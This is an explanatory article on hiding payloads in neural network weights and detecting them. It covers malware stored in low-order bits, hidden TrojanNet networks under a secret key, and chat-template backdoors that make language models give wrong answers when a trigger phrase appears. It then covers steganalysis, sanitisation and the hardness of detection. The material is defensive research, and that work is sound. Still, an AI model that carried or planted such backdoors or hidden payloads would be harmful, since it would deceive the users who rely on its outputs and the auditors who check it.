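# Detecting concealed payloads and hidden subnetworks inside neural network weights

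## What a weight file contains and what can be concealed in it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. These usually start out random, and training adjusts them until the network labels images or continues text as its developers want. Developers share a trained network by saving its weights to a file, called a checkpoint, that other people can load and run. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of these files, hosted more than 1.8 million models by 2025, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

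A language model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 16 gigabytes, and nobody can say what most of those numbers individually do. Such a file suits steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous. Mei and Stamp (2025), in *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, distinguish it from cryptography because it conceals the existence of a message rather than making the message unreadable. An older form of steganography uses digital photographs, where the last bits of each pixel's colour can change without any visible effect. In neural networks, researchers have concealed data, malicious programs, second networks and behaviours that appear only on a secret signal. The concealed material is called the payload, and the ordinary-looking model around it is the carrier. Steganalysis means testing for such hiding. A weight audit is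 broader and examines a model's weights for concealed content or behaviour, with or without running the model.

### Weights as floating-point numbers

Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. The computer holds every weight in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

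w = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − bias)

Here s is a single sign bit, f is a fraction between 0 and 1, e is the exponent field read as a whole number, and the bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. The 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, also has 8 exponent bits but only 7 fraction bits. Another 16-bit format, float16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits.

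The bfloat16 value nearest to one third has sign 0, exponent field 01111101 and fraction 0101011. The exponent field equals 125, and subtracting the bias of 127 gives a power of two of 2^−2, or 0.25. The fraction is 43/128, so the stored number is (1 + 43/128) × 0.25 = 0.333984375. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight to 0.33203125, a difference of about 0.6%. Flipping the first exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.1 × 10^38. In the 32-bit format, flipping the last fraction bit changes the same weight by only about one part in ten million.

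*From Arithmetic to Logic* gives the general rule that errors in the fraction stay bounded, while a flipped exponent bit in position j multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports a consistent result from flipping single bits inside Microsoft's language model Phi-3.5-mini, running in float16, as it answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 62.79% when the top exponent bit was flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% for every other position. The flips were in intermediate values, not stored weights, so the result is evidence about the number format more than about tampering.

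Mei and Stamp zeroed the lowest bits of every weight in nine 32-bit image classifiers, one more bit at a time, until accuracy fell by more than 1%. The models tolerated the loss of 18 to 24 of the 32 bits. AlexNet tolerated the loss of 24, which cover the whole fraction and the last bit of the exponent. It has about 60 million weights, so about 180 of its 240 megabytes contributed almost nothing to its accuracy.

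That proportion is not a safe estimate for current language models. A bfloat16 number is in effect a 32-bit number without its lowest 16 bits, so a developer who publishes in bfloat16 has already discarded most of the spare bits. By Mei and Stamp's figures, two to eight spare bits per weight would remain, though those figures come from fairly small image models.

Work on file compression gives a good idea of how conspicuous a change in the spare bits would be, because compression depends on regularity. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), the 8-bit exponents of recent language models carried only about 2.6 bits of information each, and only around 40 of the 256 possible exponent values ever occurred. The sign and fraction bits were spread almost evenly, like coin tosses. In *LCT* (2026), Zhu, Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the large weight groups of Nemotron-H-8B, a language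 model, where 9 to 11 exponent values covered at least 99% of the weights. They also calculated that, for an idealised bell curve of weights, only 0.081 bits of regularity per weight remain after the exponents are compressed.

A payload that disturbed the exponents would tend to stand out. A payload in the last fraction bits is harder to detect because those bits are already nearly random, and an encrypted payload looks random too. Each weight gives a detector less than a tenth of a bit of information, although the detector can combine billions of weights. Detection is easier when a bfloat16 model has been converted to 32 bits, because the conversion fills the lower 16 bits of every weight with zeros, and any other values there need explaining.

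### The file around the weights

The weights are stored in tensors, which are rectangular arrays of numbers, usually several to a layer. A loader needs each tensor's name, shape and number format. Most files or their companion files also hold metadata (author, licence, the model's vocabulary), and a chat model comes with a chat template. The template is a short program, typically written in the templating language Jinja2, that runs every time the model answers and turns the conversation into the exact text format the developers trained the model on. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* lists some of the template's jobs, including laying out tool descriptions, reasoning blocks and images.

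Three file formats matter most here, and they differ in how much a file can do to the person who opens it.

Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, adopted it. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out on loading, and the instructions can call almost any Python function. Opening an untrusted pickle can therefore run an attacker's program, and researchers have found malicious pickles in public repositories. One defence is to scan a file's instructions for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that reads the imports without executing anything, and warns users that the scanner is not foolproof. Another defence is a restricted loader, which permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since November 2024,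 but Kellas and colleagues found that it blocked models in 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, and library maintainers sometimes switch it off for that reason. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files.

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header, which lists the tensors and can include free text, and then the raw numbers. The raw data cannot contain gaps, which prevents a file from being valid in two formats at once. Loading a safetensors file cannot run code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) notes that the format does not include the network's architecture.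 Users must get the architecture from somewhere else, so an audit of the safetensors file alone does not cover it.

GGUF, introduced in 2023 for running language models on personal machines, packs everything into one file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, provides for metadata, a tensor list, padding and tensor data. The metadata can include a chat template, and anyone may add their own fields. GGUF also supports quantised weights, which are rounded to a few bits each to save memory. Unlike loading a pickle, loading a GGUF file is not designed to run code, but the chat template inside it is a program.

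A file format is called "safe" if opening the file does not execute code, whatever the weight values are. The safetensors library does not check those values, and Hugging Face says it accepts infinities and NaN (not-a-number) values. All three formats therefore preserve a payload in the weights, except where a conversion rounds it away.

### Four kinds of concealment

A weight file can also carry harmful material outside the tensors, such as code in a pickle, an altered chat template, or text or bytes hidden in metadata or padding. Pickle code can do harm as soon as the file is loaded, and an altered template can do harm each time the model runs. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested templates that add hidden instructions when a chosen phrase appears. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on inputs with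 the phrase, with no measurable change on other inputs and no change to any weight. The victims are whoever downloads the file and the users of anything built on it. Bytes in metadata or padding do nothing until another program reads them.

An auditor is most likely to detect concealed content in a file's templates and padding. Templates are readable text, and Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct ones among 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, few enough to compare with what the original developers published. The GGUF specification calls for padding of zero bytes, so an auditor can flag any nonzero byte there.

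**Inert data in weight values.** A payload in the spare bits is stored data. The network uses those bits in arithmetic, as it does the rest of the weights, and never executes them. If the payload is malware, a separate program on the victim's computer must extract and start it. This applies to the EvilModel experiments, which hid malware in image classifiers. Spare bits can also carry confidential files out of a firm. An employee, or an intruder in the training system, writes the files into a model that the firm then publishes, and an accomplice downloads it. This harms the firm, and the model's users notice nothing.

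A **hidden network** is a second working network that uses the same weights as the carrier, reassembled according to a secret key. Without the key, the carrier does only its declared job. Harm requires the key, software to apply it, and someone who wants to run the second network. The victim might be a firm whose proprietary model is smuggled out inside an ordinary one, or a buyer or regulator who approved the declared model without knowing it contained another. Rounding off the last bits of every weight would destroy data stored there, but a hidden network would probably survive for the same reason the carrier does.

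A **backdoor** is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, activates it. Fogel and colleagues list three published ways to plant one: poisoning the training data, training the model further to produce the behaviour, and editing the weights directly. Ordinary use of the model can set off a backdoor, so it needs no extractor or key on the victim's machine. It harms the user and anyone who relies on the output. The severity depends on what the model is allowed to do. An agent with access to passwords can do more damage than a model that only assigns labels.

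The categories can overlap, since one file could hold both a backdoor and a stolen document. They also call for different evidence. Stored data and hidden networks leave the carrier model's behaviour nearly unchanged, so querying it will not reveal them. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour, but only on inputs the auditor may never think to try.

### What the auditor has to work with

An auditor who has only the file can parse its format, read any code or template it contains, check the padding and compute statistics on the weights.

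Concealed content is much easier to detect with a reference checkpoint, a trusted earlier version of the same model. If the suspect file is meant to be an exact copy, any difference is suspicious. Often, though, the file is meant to differ, because further training changes weights for legitimate reasons and quantisation changes nearly all of them. Under ggml's specification, tensor data need only be "close or identical" to the original. Fogel and colleagues note that the original developers mostly publish full-precision weights, while volunteers produce the quantised files that people use. To make a meaningful comparison, an auditor of such a file would have to repeat the volunteer's conversion with the same software. GGUF metadata can name the parent model, but the file's creator fills in that field, so it may be wrong.

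White-box access lets an inspector run the model and see all its weights and activations, the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer. With black-box access, the inspector sees only the model's answers to queries, which is enough to look for a backdoor's effects but not to detect inert data hidden in the weights.

Access to the training data lets an auditor search for poisoned examples. Even if the data is clean, an attacker could have edited the weights after training. A developer that audits its own model may have all of these kinds of access. Someone who downloads a stranger's model will often have only the file and a computer to run it on.

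### Error rates and AUROC

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. A false positive is a clean model that the detector flags, and a false negative is a tampered model that it misses.

Suppose a test scores five clean models at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four tampered ones at 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the test flags models that score above 0.5, it flags one of the five clean models, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four tampered models, a false negative rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive, but the test then misses half the tampered models.

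Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of a tampered and a clean model, and the tampered model scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a detector that scored every tampered model above every clean one would get 1.

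When tampering is rare, a test with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files. If one in a thousand held a tampered model, a test that caught all 180 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,800 false alarms, ten for every real case.

Small test sets also make false negative rates hard to estimate. Kellas and colleagues' own loader blocked all 84 malicious pickle files in their collection and refused about 20% of 252 harmless ones. But a loader that missed 3% of malicious files would still block all 84 about one time in thirteen. Even that calculation assumes the samples resemble future attacks, and a measured false negative rate covers only the kinds of tampering the testers included.

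## Experiments on data and programs stored in weight values

Anyone who can edit a weight file can store another file inside it, whether malware or a stolen document. Since 2020, researchers have measured how much data fits and whether anyone would notice it. They have mostly used real malware as the payload, because they can then test the concealment with existing antivirus software.

### From StegoNet to MaleficNet

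StegoNet, the first of these experiments, was published in 2020 and wrote malware into the low-order bits of a network's weights. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) reports that several steganalysis tools missed the payload, though the network carrying it lost some accuracy.

A year later, Wang, Liu and Cui's *EvilModel* (2021) put 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB version of the image classifier AlexNet, which reduced its accuracy by about 1%. The researchers submitted some of the altered models to 58 antivirus engines, and none detected the malware.

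MaleficNet followed in 2022. It uses a radio technique to spread each bit of the payload thinly over many weights, and adds error-correcting redundancy so that the payload is recoverable even if some of it is damaged. One of its inventors works at the research institute SRI, whose *A new security threat to AI models* reports that models carrying the payload lost little or no accuracy and that malware scanners and statistical tests failed to find it. SRI also describes earlier payloads as easy for antivirus software to detect, which is hard to reconcile with the EvilModel result, in which 58 antivirus engines detected nothing.

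Agrawal, Jou and colleagues (2023) measured how much hidden data a model's weights can hold in *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models*. They trained ten kinds of model to sort malware into ten families, then overwrote the lowest bits of every weight with text from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one more bit at a time, until accuracy fell by 1%. The models tolerated losing 19 to 27 bits per weight. Total capacity ranged from 7 KB in a simple statistical model with 2,560 weights to 44.7 MB in InceptionV3, an image network with about 24 million weights.

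Those bit counts are probably too high for models with harder tasks. In *Model X-Ray*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2024) overwrote low-order bits in well-known networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories. With 16 bits overwritten, accuracy hardly changed. With 20, DenseNet121 fell from 74% to 71%, but MobileNet fell from 70% to 34% and the small version of MobileNetV3 from 68% to 5%. Even 16 bits may sometimes be too many. Agrawal and colleagues found that the original layers of their InceptionV3 began to fail at 15, while Gilkarov and Dubin saw no loss at 16 in the same architecture. The two groups used the network for different tasks, which may account for the difference.

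Even at a cautious one spare bit per weight, a model with a billion weights would hold 125 MB, more than three times EvilModel's payload. A language model with eight billion weights would hold 1 GB at one bit per weight and 2 GB at two.

### Who can use a stored payload

Malware stored in weights does not run by itself, so the EvilModel scenario relies on a receiver program on the victim's machine to collect the pieces, reassemble them and start the malware.

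The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik thought this requirement removed most of the method's appeal. In Vice's *Researchers Hid Malware Inside an AI's 'Neurons' and It Worked Scarily Well*, he objected that extraction turns the payload back into ordinary malware, which security software may then catch. He also objected that an attacker who can already run an extraction program on the target probably controls that machine, and so has less need to hide anything in a model.

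Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues think the extractor is easier to deliver than that. People who download models often install the accompanying software without inspecting it, and the extractor could come with that software. It could also be in the model file if the file is a pickle, since loading a pickle can run code. Hitaj and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Model?*, built a proof of concept that extracts itself this way.

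These replies show that an attack is possible, but both depend on a route that existing defences cover. A safetensors file cannot carry the extractor, and a reviewer can read the code in a software package. Hiding the malware in the weights helps an attacker get a large program past a download filter, but the attacker still needs another way to run code.

Olejnik's objections are much weaker when the payload is confidential data being smuggled out of a firm. An accomplice can download the published model and extract the documents on a private machine that no security software monitors, and no victim has to run anything. A developer about to release a model therefore has at least as much reason to check its low-order bits as a user who downloads one.

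### Why signature scanners fail

Antivirus programs rely heavily on signatures, which are byte sequences copied from known malware, and search each file for an exact match. Storing a payload in the low-order bits of weights separates its bytes. If the payload takes up the lowest eight bits of each 32-bit weight, for example, three bytes of ordinary weight data separate each payload byte from the next, so a signature of even two consecutive bytes will not match.

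A scanner could extract the low-order bits, join them and search the result for known signatures. This would require guessing how many bits per weight the payload uses, which tensors hold it and in what order. Even with the right guesses, the search would miss an encrypted payload, because the encrypted bytes match no signature.

Hugging Face checks uploads with a pickle scanner and the antivirus program ClamAV, but neither covers payloads in the weights, as Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) point out in *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense*. A clean scan result on a model page is therefore not evidence that the weights are free of payloads.

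### Statistical tests on the low-order bits

Steganalysis does not need to know the payload. It asks whether the weights have the statistical properties that clean weights normally have.

A simple test for hidden data counts the ones among the last bits of a million weights. If those bits behave like coin tosses, about 500,000 of them will be ones, with a standard deviation of 500. If someone has replaced them with plain English text, the count will be lower, because every character's byte in standard ASCII begins with a 0. Even if the other seven bits split evenly, only seven bits in sixteen will be ones. The count then drops to 437,500, which is 125 standard deviations below the expected value.

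If the same text is encrypted first, the test fails. A good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key, so the count goes back to about 500,000. More elaborate tests of neighbouring bit pairs or byte frequencies fail for the same reason. The last bits of a clean 32-bit weight also look random, because they hold the smallest part of the sum of millions of tiny training adjustments, and nothing in the network depends on them.

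Some programs are nearly random even without encryption. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the randomness of two malware samples on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A JavaScript script scored 0.60 and a compiled program scored 0.99.

In clean weights, the first fraction bits are 0 slightly more often than 1, because small weights are more common than large ones even within the range covered by a single exponent value. The difference shrinks quickly from one bit to the next and is negligible in the lowest ones. A payload removes this skew only if it reaches the upper fraction bits. Detectors should therefore do better when a payload occupies more bits per weight, as they do in experiments.

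### Model X-Ray

There is no public collection of models in which attackers have actually hidden payloads, so examples for training a detector are scarce. Gilkarov and Dubin make their own by writing malware samples into ordinary models. Their first detector needed about 40,000 such models for training. It was effective only on very small networks, of about 2,000 weights, and only when the payload filled at least half of each weight.

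Model X-Ray, the second detector, needs only six models: three clean ones and an attacked copy of each. It treats detection as an image comparison problem.

The program splits every 32-bit weight into four bytes and reads each byte as a shade of grey from 0 to 255. The first bytes of all the weights form one square image, the second bytes form another, and so on. The first image shows the sign and most of the exponent, and the last two show only low-order fraction bits. The program then joins the four images into one and shrinks it to 100 or 256 pixels a side.

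Second, a small neural network learns to map each picture to a point in space. It is trained on three pictures at a time, two from the same class (clean or attacked) and one from the other, until the matching pair lies close together and the third picture lies farther away.

Third, the detector places a new model's picture in the same space and measures its distance to the average clean example and to the average attacked one. In an illustration from the paper, a model lies 0.27 from the clean average and 0.56 from the attacked average, so the detector labels it clean. A variant gives the new model the label of its nearest example.

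The main experiment used well-known image networks with up to 10 million weights. Gilkarov and Dubin trained their detectors on three architectures and tested them on five others. They built a separate detector for each payload depth from 1 to 23 bits per weight and repeated the training 50 times. Accuracy in the table covers both clean and attacked models, so guessing would score 50%.

| Bits overwritten in each weight | Share of the file | Accuracy on unfamiliar networks |
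|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 55–65% |
| 3 | 9% | about 60% |
| 4 | 12.5% | about 70% |
| 5 | 16% | about 80% |
| 6 or more | 19% or more | 100% |

The detector has two versions, and each row shows the better result. The version with the perfect scores uses a network originally designed to find hidden messages in photographs. The other version scored between 90% and 100% at six bits or more.

Gilkarov and Dubin then applied the detectors trained on these small networks to networks with 10 to 100 million weights. Accuracy was at least 70% for payloads of six bits or more per weight, but it reached 100% only at 16 bits or more, when the payload fills at least half the file.

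Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the five test architectures provide only five clean models. Repeating the training 50 times does not add more. A detector that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still classify all five correctly about one time in six.

An auditor also does not know in advance how deep a payload goes, so testing a single detector on every depth is fairer than testing 23 specialised ones. Gilkarov and Dubin scored single detectors by giving half the weight to accuracy on clean models and half to average accuracy on attacked ones, with shallow payloads counting more. The best detector scored about 0.85. Since accuracy on attacked models cannot exceed 1, accuracy on clean models must have been at least 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. The score therefore shows only that the false positive rate was at most 30%, or up to 300 false alarms per thousand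 clean models.

The researchers filled the chosen bits of each test model with repeated copies of malware. The detector may have learned to spot the repetition, or patterns in the malware itself, neither of which would appear in an encrypted payload. The experiments also provide little evidence about payloads that take up only a small part of a large file.

In a small side test, Gilkarov and Dubin recreated MaleficNet's attack on three architectures and ran their existing detectors, without further training, on the 13 attacked models and three clean ones. The best results they list reached 80%, which is some evidence that a detector trained on simple overwriting can pick up a very different way of storing data. But they selected those results from a large number of runs, and the version that had perfect scores in the main experiment had no success here. A detector that called all 16 files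 attacked would have been right 81% of the time.

Model X-Ray detects malware in some image networks, contrary to a 2025 claim by Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues that no public method detects malware in neural networks. Their claim may well hold for language models. Gilkarov and Dubin tested only image networks with 32-bit weights, and they note that other number formats would need a different image representation. *MEASER* (2025), a study of attacks on open language models, reports that an existing low-order-bit detector missed its payloads and that computing detailed statistics over billions of weights would take a prohibitive amount of computation.

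When the file should be an exact copy of a reference checkpoint, comparing the two directly reveals even an encrypted payload, so none of this is necessary.

### Removing a payload without looking for it

Because detection is uncertain, several researchers prefer sanitisation, which alters every model so that any payload becomes unreadable. Security teams similarly rebuild each incoming office document from its safe parts, even if nothing seems wrong with it. Gilkarov and Dubin's 2025 paper applies this idea to pickle files and reports a 100% success rate, but that figure covers only code in the pickle instructions, not data in the weights.

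Sanitising weights is attractive because the model does not depend on their exact values, but a payload in the low-order bits does. Suppose a low-order payload bit determines whether a weight is 0.333984375 or 0.33203125. Rounding to the nearest hundredth gives 0.33 in both cases, which erases the bit. Quantisation rounds every weight in a model in this way. Converting a 32-bit model to bfloat16 also removes anything stored in the bits that the shorter format drops.

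Overwriting is more direct. The defender chooses a number of low-order bits and replaces them all with unrelated ones. Foundjem and colleagues prove that a payload stored only in those bits cannot then be recovered. The extractor's reading, R, consists only of replacement bits and contains no information about the payload, P, so their mutual information I(P; R) = 0. Error correction cannot help because it needs surviving parts of the message to rebuild the rest, and none remain.

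Fine-tuning (a short round of further training) and adding random noise both change the weights without targeting the payload bits, so how much of a payload they destroy depends on how far the weights move.

Foundjem and colleagues compared seven treatments on four transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Two were text models and two were image models, with 86 to 125 million weights each. The payloads were the JavaScript script and the compiled program, and the bit-level treatments applied to the lowest 19 bits of each weight. The researchers then measured the percentage of payload bits that an extractor still read correctly. The ideal result for the defender is 50%, the same as random guessing. A result far below 50% would be no better for the defender, because if every bit were wrong, the attacker could recover the payload by flipping them all.

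| Treatment | Payload bits still correct | Time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting with a fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.04 s |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 50.1% | 0.9 s |
| Overwriting with GrayShield's varying pattern | 50.3% | 0.05 s |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean examples | 54.7% | 13.2 s |
| Adding random noise | 68.5% | 0.6 s |
| Changing selected weights | 90.0% | 1.5 s |
| Flipping scattered bits at random | 97.3% | 2.6 s |

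Replacing all the low-order bits with random values destroys the payload. Flipping a few scattered bits at random does little damage, and in this experiment the flips changed only about a thirtieth as many bits as overwriting did. Noise gave inconsistent results, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, because weak noise changes only the lowest bits and leaves the rest of the payload unchanged.

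All seven treatments had little effect on accuracy. Fine-tuning reduced it the most, by 0.38 percentage points, and the others changed it by 0.1 points or less. Foundjem and colleagues tested each model on 512 examples, so a single answer is worth 0.2 points and the smaller differences are not meaningful. Fine-tuning also needs clean training data from a source the defender trusts.

GrayShield, the researchers' own method, fills the bits from a counting sequence in which only one bit changes at each step, starting at a different place in each tensor. It disturbs the overall distribution of weights about 25 times less than a fixed pattern does, and its results vary less from model to model. But the proof of erasure applies equally to both, so the fixed pattern would be enough for a defender who only wants to remove the payload.

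These results may not carry over to today's language models. All four test models are small and use 32-bit weights, where 19 bits are easy to spare. A bfloat16 weight has only seven fraction bits, and Foundjem and colleagues did not test how overwriting some of them would affect a model's answers. The proof also covers only the bits the defender overwrites, so a payload stored in higher bits is unaffected. It also does not rule out a new payload inserted afterwards, which is a good reason for a developer to make sanitisation the last step before publishing a file.

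### Reordering neurons

Sanitisation by reordering changes where the file stores the weights without changing their values. This is possible because the neurons within a layer have no natural order.

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. The first neuron multiplies the inputs by 3 and −1 and adds the results. The second does the same with 0.5 and 2. Each neuron passes on its sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 2 times the first neuron's result plus 4 times the second's.

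For the inputs 2 and 1, the first neuron gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the second gives 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3. The output is 2 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 22. Swapping the two neurons, along with their output weights, changes the sum to 4 × 3 + 2 × 5, which is still 22. The original and swapped networks give the same output for every other input too, because they add the same two products.

| | Weights in the order the file stores them | Output |
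|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, −1, 0.5, 2, 2, 4 | 22 |
| Reordered | 0.5, 2, 3, −1, 4, 2 | 22 |

All six positions now hold a different number. A program that reads hidden bits in file order would get them scrambled, and in a real network it could not find the right order by trial and error. A layer with 512 neurons has about 10^1166 possible orders. (The same freedom can also serve a concealer, as a secret key to a hidden network.)

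Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues prove the general case. Write a layer's calculation as Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights and b a list of constants. Let P be a matrix that shuffles a list and Pᵀ the matrix that restores the original order. Then

Pᵀ(PWx + Pb) = Wx + b

because shuffling and restoring cancel out. The file stores only the shuffled weights PW and constants Pb, and a small added step restores the order of the results each time the layer runs. A similar argument covers the convolutional layers of image networks, where the defender shuffles whole channels.

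The experiments tested the reordering method on five sizes of ResNet, a family of image networks, trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Payloads of 100, 1,024 and 10,240 bytes were hidden in the networks using MaleficNet. Reordering made the payload unreadable in every network at every size and left accuracy unchanged.

They compared this with retraining and with pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. Payloads stored with error correction can survive some of these measures, and this one survived nearly all the retraining and most of the pruning. Pruning began to make the payload unreadable only when it removed three-quarters of the weights. At that level, the three largest networks had lost more than a fifth of their accuracy, and the payload was still readable in the two smallest.

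Fine-tuning was much more effective against payloads in Foundjem and colleagues' experiment, where it left only 54.7% of the payload bits correct. However, they counted raw bits, and most of their payloads had no protection against errors. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested whether the whole payload could still be recovered from storage designed to withstand damage. Their test is more useful to a defender who does not know which method an attacker used, and by that standard retraining is not a dependable defence.

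Reordering slows the network because restoring the order after every layer takes time. The smallest ResNet ran 26% slower and the largest 48% slower, while loading took at most about a third of a second longer. A slowdown that large would be a serious expense for a company that serves a large model to millions of users. Shuffling only part of the network reduces the slowdown. Shuffling about a quarter of the weights was enough in the larger ResNets, and about three-quarters in the smaller ones, but Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that someone might still reconstruct a partly scrambled payload.

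Rearranging the next layer to match, as in the two-neuron example, mostly removes the need for the added step. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues consider this version less safe, and they acknowledge that future payloads could be designed to survive reordering. They tested only ResNets and small payloads, the largest about 1/3,600 the size of EvilModel's. They expect the method to work on language models because the proof extends to them, but they did not test this.

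Reordering the weights scrambles a payload without deleting any of it, so anyone who has kept the original model can match the weights up and recover the order. This matters little to a user who only wants to keep malware from assembling itself, but overwriting or rounding the weights is better for a firm that wants to stop its documents from leaving.

Every form of sanitisation also makes investigation harder. The treated file no longer matches the original developer's published checksum, so later users cannot confirm where it came from. Overwriting and rounding also destroy the evidence that a payload was there. A firm that suspects a leak should save an untouched copy of the model before cleaning it.

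## Networks hidden inside other networks under a secret key

Unlike data stored in the low-order bits, a hidden network would probably survive rounding or overwriting. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) introduced one such design, TrojanNet. In the paper's scenario, an industrial spy smuggles out a company's proprietary model inside an innocuous image classifier meant for public release.

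### One set of weights, two tasks

TrojanNet shuffles the individual weights within each layer, so the shuffled network computes a different function. The reordering used for sanitisation moves whole neurons instead, which leaves the output unchanged.

A model with inputs a, b and c and weights 3, −1 and 2 computes 3a − b + 2c. With the same weights in the order 2, 3, −1, it computes 2a + 3b − c. For the inputs 1, 2 and 1, the first order gives 3 and the second gives 7.

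Three weights are too few to make both formulas useful, but a layer with tens of thousands of weights has plenty. Training adds the error on the public task, with the weights in their normal order, to the error on the secret task, with the weights in the secret order, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum. A pseudorandom generator produces the secret order from a key, which can be a few hundred bits or even a memorable password. Without the key, the carrier does no better on the secret task than a random network.

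Guo and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet50, an image network with about 25.6 million weights. They used four image datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in ten and a hundred categories), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The table compares networks trained for one task with a single network that performs all four, using its weights in a different order for each. The figures are averages over five runs.

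| Task | Accuracy when trained alone | Accuracy when four tasks share the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% |
| SVHN | 97.94% | 97.73% |
| GTSRB | 97.61% | 97.52% |

The largest loss is 0.62 percentage points. An inspector could not use it as a warning sign without knowing what the same network would have scored with nothing hidden in it, and ordinary training choices can easily change the score by more.

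In a further test, ten networks trained for the same task shared one set of weights under ten keys. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2.9% on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet18 lost more accuracy, which supports the explanation that hidden networks use spare capacity. All of these are image networks, and language models may have more or less spare capacity.

### The inspector's problem

Guo and colleagues assume that the inspector has all the weights, knows how TrojanNet works and even has labelled examples of the secret task, but lacks the key. This is reasonable for a security team checking whether its own company's model is leaking. A regulator examining someone else's model, however, would usually not know what the secret task might be.

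The inspector's question is whether any reordering of the weights performs the secret task. Write h for the network, h_π for the same network with its weights in the order π, and x_i and y_i for the n examples and their correct answers. The function ℓ measures the error on one example, and L is the largest average error the inspector would count as success. The question is then whether some π exists for which

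(1/n) × Σ ℓ(h_π(x_i), y_i) < L

Guo and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. It belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, because anyone with a candidate order can run the reordered network on the examples and measure the error. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast general method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but the question, known as P versus NP, remains open.

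The proof turns an NP-complete puzzle into a question about reordering. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that exactly one variable in each given group of three is true. A weight of 1 stands for true and −1 for false. Each group becomes an example in which its three variables have the input 1, all other variables have the input 0, and the correct output is −1. Three weights of 1 or −1 add up to −1 only if exactly one of them is 1.

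Suppose there are four variables, the weights are 1, −1, −1 and −1, and the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. With the 1 in first place, the outputs are −1 and −3, so the second group fails. With the 1 in second place, both outputs are −1, which solves the puzzle. Placing the weights is the same as choosing which variables are true, so a fast way to find good reorderings would also solve these puzzles. The full proof also allows negated variables and repeats the question for every possible number of true variables. A similar proof for classifiers starts from a puzzle about circular orderings.

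### Worst-case and typical-case hardness

Guo and colleagues' theorem is an NP-completeness result, which is weaker than their conclusion that detecting a TrojanNet is computationally infeasible. NP-completeness is a worst-case property. If P and NP differ, no fast method works for every network and every set of examples, but the failures could be limited to artificial inputs that no inspector will ever meet. Both proofs use linear models with no hidden layers and examples built to encode a puzzle. They don't show how hard detection is for a particular ResNet50 trained on photographs in the usual way.

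A concealer needs typical-case hardness, meaning that a carrier made with a random key is almost always hard to recognise. NP-completeness does not guarantee this. The logic problem SAT is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could coexist with SAT solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Cryptographers base their systems on assumptions of typical-case hardness, and some backdoors have a cryptographic proof of undetectability, but the TrojanNet theorem does not provide such a proof.

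The theorem also covers only one method of detection, which is searching for a reordering of the weights that makes the network perform the secret task. It does not rule out detecting the hidden network through a statistical trace in the weights or an anomaly elsewhere in the file.

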